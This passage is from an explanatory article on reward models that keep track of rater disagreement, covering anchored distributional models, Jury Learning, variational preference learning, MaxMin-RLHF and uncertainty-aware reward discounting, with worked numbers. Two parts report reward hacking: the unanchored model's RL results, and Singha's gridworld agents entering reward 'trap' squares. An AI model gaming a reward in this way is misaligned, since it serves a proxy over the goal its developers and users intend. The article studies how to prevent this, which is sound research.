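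The extra freedom creates an identification problem, meaning that different values fit the data equally well. A 70% preference for B fits a gap of 0.74 between the means if both standard deviations are 1, and a gap of 7.4 if both are 10. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every mean, leaves all preference probabilities unchanged. Even unlimited comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute size of the disagreement.

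Fang and colleagues fix the scale with coarse quality labels, which they call anchors. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels that record whether it exceeds a low threshold and a high one, much like rating it bad, normal or good. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and that 90% of people put response B above the first and 30% above the second. In a normal distribution, the mean r is then 1.28 standard deviations above the low threshold and 0.52 below the high one. The thresholds are 2 apart, which equals 1.81 standard deviations, so the standard deviation s is 1.11 and r is 0.42.

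A more divisive response might clear the low threshold for only 75% of people but the high one for 40%. By the same calculation, its mean is 0.45 and its standard deviation is 2.16. The two responses have nearly the same average, but opinions of the second are about twice as spread out.

In practice, Fang and colleagues scored the responses with an existing reward model or a language model judge and set the thresholds from the distribution of those scores, rather than collecting anchors from people. On MultiPref, anchors from the existing reward model raised RewardBench accuracy to 82.1%, compared with 73.2% for the normal model without anchors and 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model with soft labels. On a second benchmark, however, one anchored model scored 58.2%, below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%.

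Anchored models also did better in best-of-n sampling and stayed stable during reinforcement learning, while the unanchored normal model soon led to reward hacking. Fixing the scale alone cannot explain the best-of-n result, because shifting or rescaling all the scores leaves the same response on top. The anchors probably helped mainly by adding information about quality from strong outside models, which the other reward models in the comparison did not receive.

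In theory, each anchor label reflects one person's opinion of a response, but in the experiments all the anchors for a response came from a single outside score. The predicted spread may therefore partly reflect how hard that score was to predict rather than how much people disagree. Collecting anchors from several people per response would avoid this problem.

### Keeping track of who disagreed

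A distributional reward model can show that opinions differ without showing who holds them. *Jury Learning*, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a model to predict each rater's own label for an item, rather than the majority label, using the text and the rater's identity and group memberships. A developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system samples matching raters and combines their predicted verdicts.

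Gordon and colleagues asked online content moderators to choose juries for classifying toxic comments. The moderators chose diverse juries, which changed 14% of the classifications. Developers using this method must decide who should be on the jury and state that choice, which a majority vote hides. The method also depends on accurate predictions for individual raters, which are hard to make for those with few labels.

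Poddar and colleagues (2024) personalize the reward model without needing to know a user's group. Their method, variational preference learning, summarizes a user's past comparisons as a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers. The reward for a response then depends on z as well as on the prompt and the response. Training maximizes

average log-probability of the user's labels given z − KL divergence of the estimated z from a standard normal distribution

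The first term favors values of z that explain the user's choices, and the second limits how much the model infers from a few labels. Someone who has picked the shorter answer in several comparisons gets a z that raises the scores of other short answers. In simulated control tasks and on language datasets with diverse users, Poddar and colleagues found that this method predicted preferences more accurately than a pooled reward model. They also had to adjust the scale of different users' rewards, because comparisons don't determine that scale.

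MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for one policy that treats the worst-off group as well as possible. It first sorts raters into groups by alternating between two steps: assigning raters to the reward model that best explains their labels, and refitting each reward model to its raters. The policy then maximizes

the lowest average reward of any group − β × KL divergence

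In the earlier example with three answers about sleep, 60% of people valued the short answer at 1.0 and the answer with headings at 0.5, while the other 40% valued them at 0.3 and 0.9. Without a KL penalty, the best policy under this objective gives the short answer 36% of the time and the one with headings 64%. Both groups then get an average utility of 0.68. Always giving the short answer would raise the overall average to 0.72 but leave the minority with 0.3.

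Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method raised win rates by more than 16% on average over ordinary RLHF, and by more than 33% for minority groups, without making the majority worse off. However, the objective ignores group size, so the policy in the sleep example would be the same if the second group were 1% of the population instead of 40%. The objective also requires comparing rewards between groups. Adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change how well they fit its labels, but it can change which group appears worst off, so the developer has to decide how to align the scales.

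### Discounting rewards on which raters disagree

Some methods keep a record of disagreement in order to avoid it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value of an action by a measure of uncertainty:

score = value / (1 + λ(α × model disagreement + β × rater disagreement))

Here β weights rater disagreement and is unrelated to the KL penalty. The formula penalizes disagreement among several learned models, as the conservative scores from reward-model ensembles do, but it also penalizes disagreement among simulated raters. With Singha's settings (λ = 2, α = β = 0.5), the score is the value divided by one plus the sum of the two disagreements, each measured as a standard deviation.

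Singha tested the method on small grids where a "trap" square offered a reward but harmed the true goal. On the smallest grid, an ordinary learning agent entered the trap about 16 times per episode. Discounting for rater disagreement alone reduced this to 9, discounting for model disagreement alone to 4, and discounting for both to about 0. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without discounting for them reduced it only to 13.5, so most of the improvement came from the discounting.

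Singha made the task easier by giving one of the three simulated raters a noise level of 1.0 on traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so rater disagreement marked the traps by design. The experiment therefore can't show whether human raters disagree more about responses that exploit a reward. Raters who share a bias may agree about those responses.

It's also unclear how well the agent performed its task. Its observed return of 9.1 suggests that it reached the goal, which was worth 10. But its true return was −4.0, which is what it would get by wandering for all 40 steps with a penalty of 0.1 per step. Singha reports an average gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns, but these two differ by 13.1.

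The formula could also penalize answers that a minority strongly prefers. Suppose ten raters all score one answer 5. Seven of them score another answer 4, and the other three score it 10. The second answer has the higher average, 5.8, but its standard deviation is 2.9. With no model disagreement, the formula scores the first answer 5 and the second only about 1.5. The policy would choose the first answer, even though seven raters prefer it by only one point and the other three prefer the second by five.

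Distributional reward models carry the same risk when a developer uses them cautiously. Fang and colleagues found that ranking responses by a lower point in the predicted distribution improved the gold reward in best-of-n sampling. At the tenth percentile, the two example responses from earlier would score −1.0 and −2.3, so the policy would avoid the more divisive one even though its average is slightly higher. A single gold model can't measure the loss to people who would have preferred the divisive response.

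### The same labels under both approaches

For the earlier pair about sleep, the table shows the preference for B that each method would learn from a 70–30 split, given plenty of labels.

| Method | Learned preference for B |
|---|---|
| Majority label | 100% |
| Soft label | 70% |
| Conservative loss, e = 0.3 | 58% |
| Robust loss, e = 0.3 | 100% |
| Per-user model, if tastes are fixed | 100% for seven people, 0% for three |

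The same 70/30 split of labels in favor of B can arise because everyone prefers B and 30% of labels are mistakes, or because three people in ten prefer A. In the first case, the robust loss is right and the soft label preserves the mistakes. In the second, the per-user model is right and the robust loss discards the minority's preference. No loss that uses only the pooled split can be right in both cases.

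Tests with random flips favor methods that remove disagreement. The experimenter starts with labels assumed to be correct, flips some for training, and checks how well each method predicts the originals. A method that discards every minority label can do very well. A per-user model gains nothing, because the flips are unrelated to who gave the label and create no differences between users for z to represent. Chowdhury, Duan, Pan and their colleagues all used added flips, so their results show how well their methods remove accidental errors, but not how they handle real differences in taste.

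If the judge is deterministic, an experimenter can't tell the two approaches apart. Every soft label is 0 or 1, the correct flip rate is zero, raters never disagree, and all users have the same preferences. The conservative and robust losses therefore reduce to ordinary DPO, and MaxMin-RLHF reduces to ordinary RLHF with one group. The experimenter could wrongly conclude that none of these methods matters, when the simulation contained nothing for them to correct or preserve.

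Repeated judgments could help developers combine the approaches. With e = 0.15, the slip rate estimated earlier from raters who contradicted themselves, the robust loss would turn the 70–30 split into a 79% preference for B, an estimate of how many people would choose B if nobody made slips. With e = 0.3, based on disagreement between people, the loss would treat all the minority's labels as mistakes. A per-user model could apply the e = 0.15 correction to each person's labels, removing some of their slips without replacing their tastes with the majority's.
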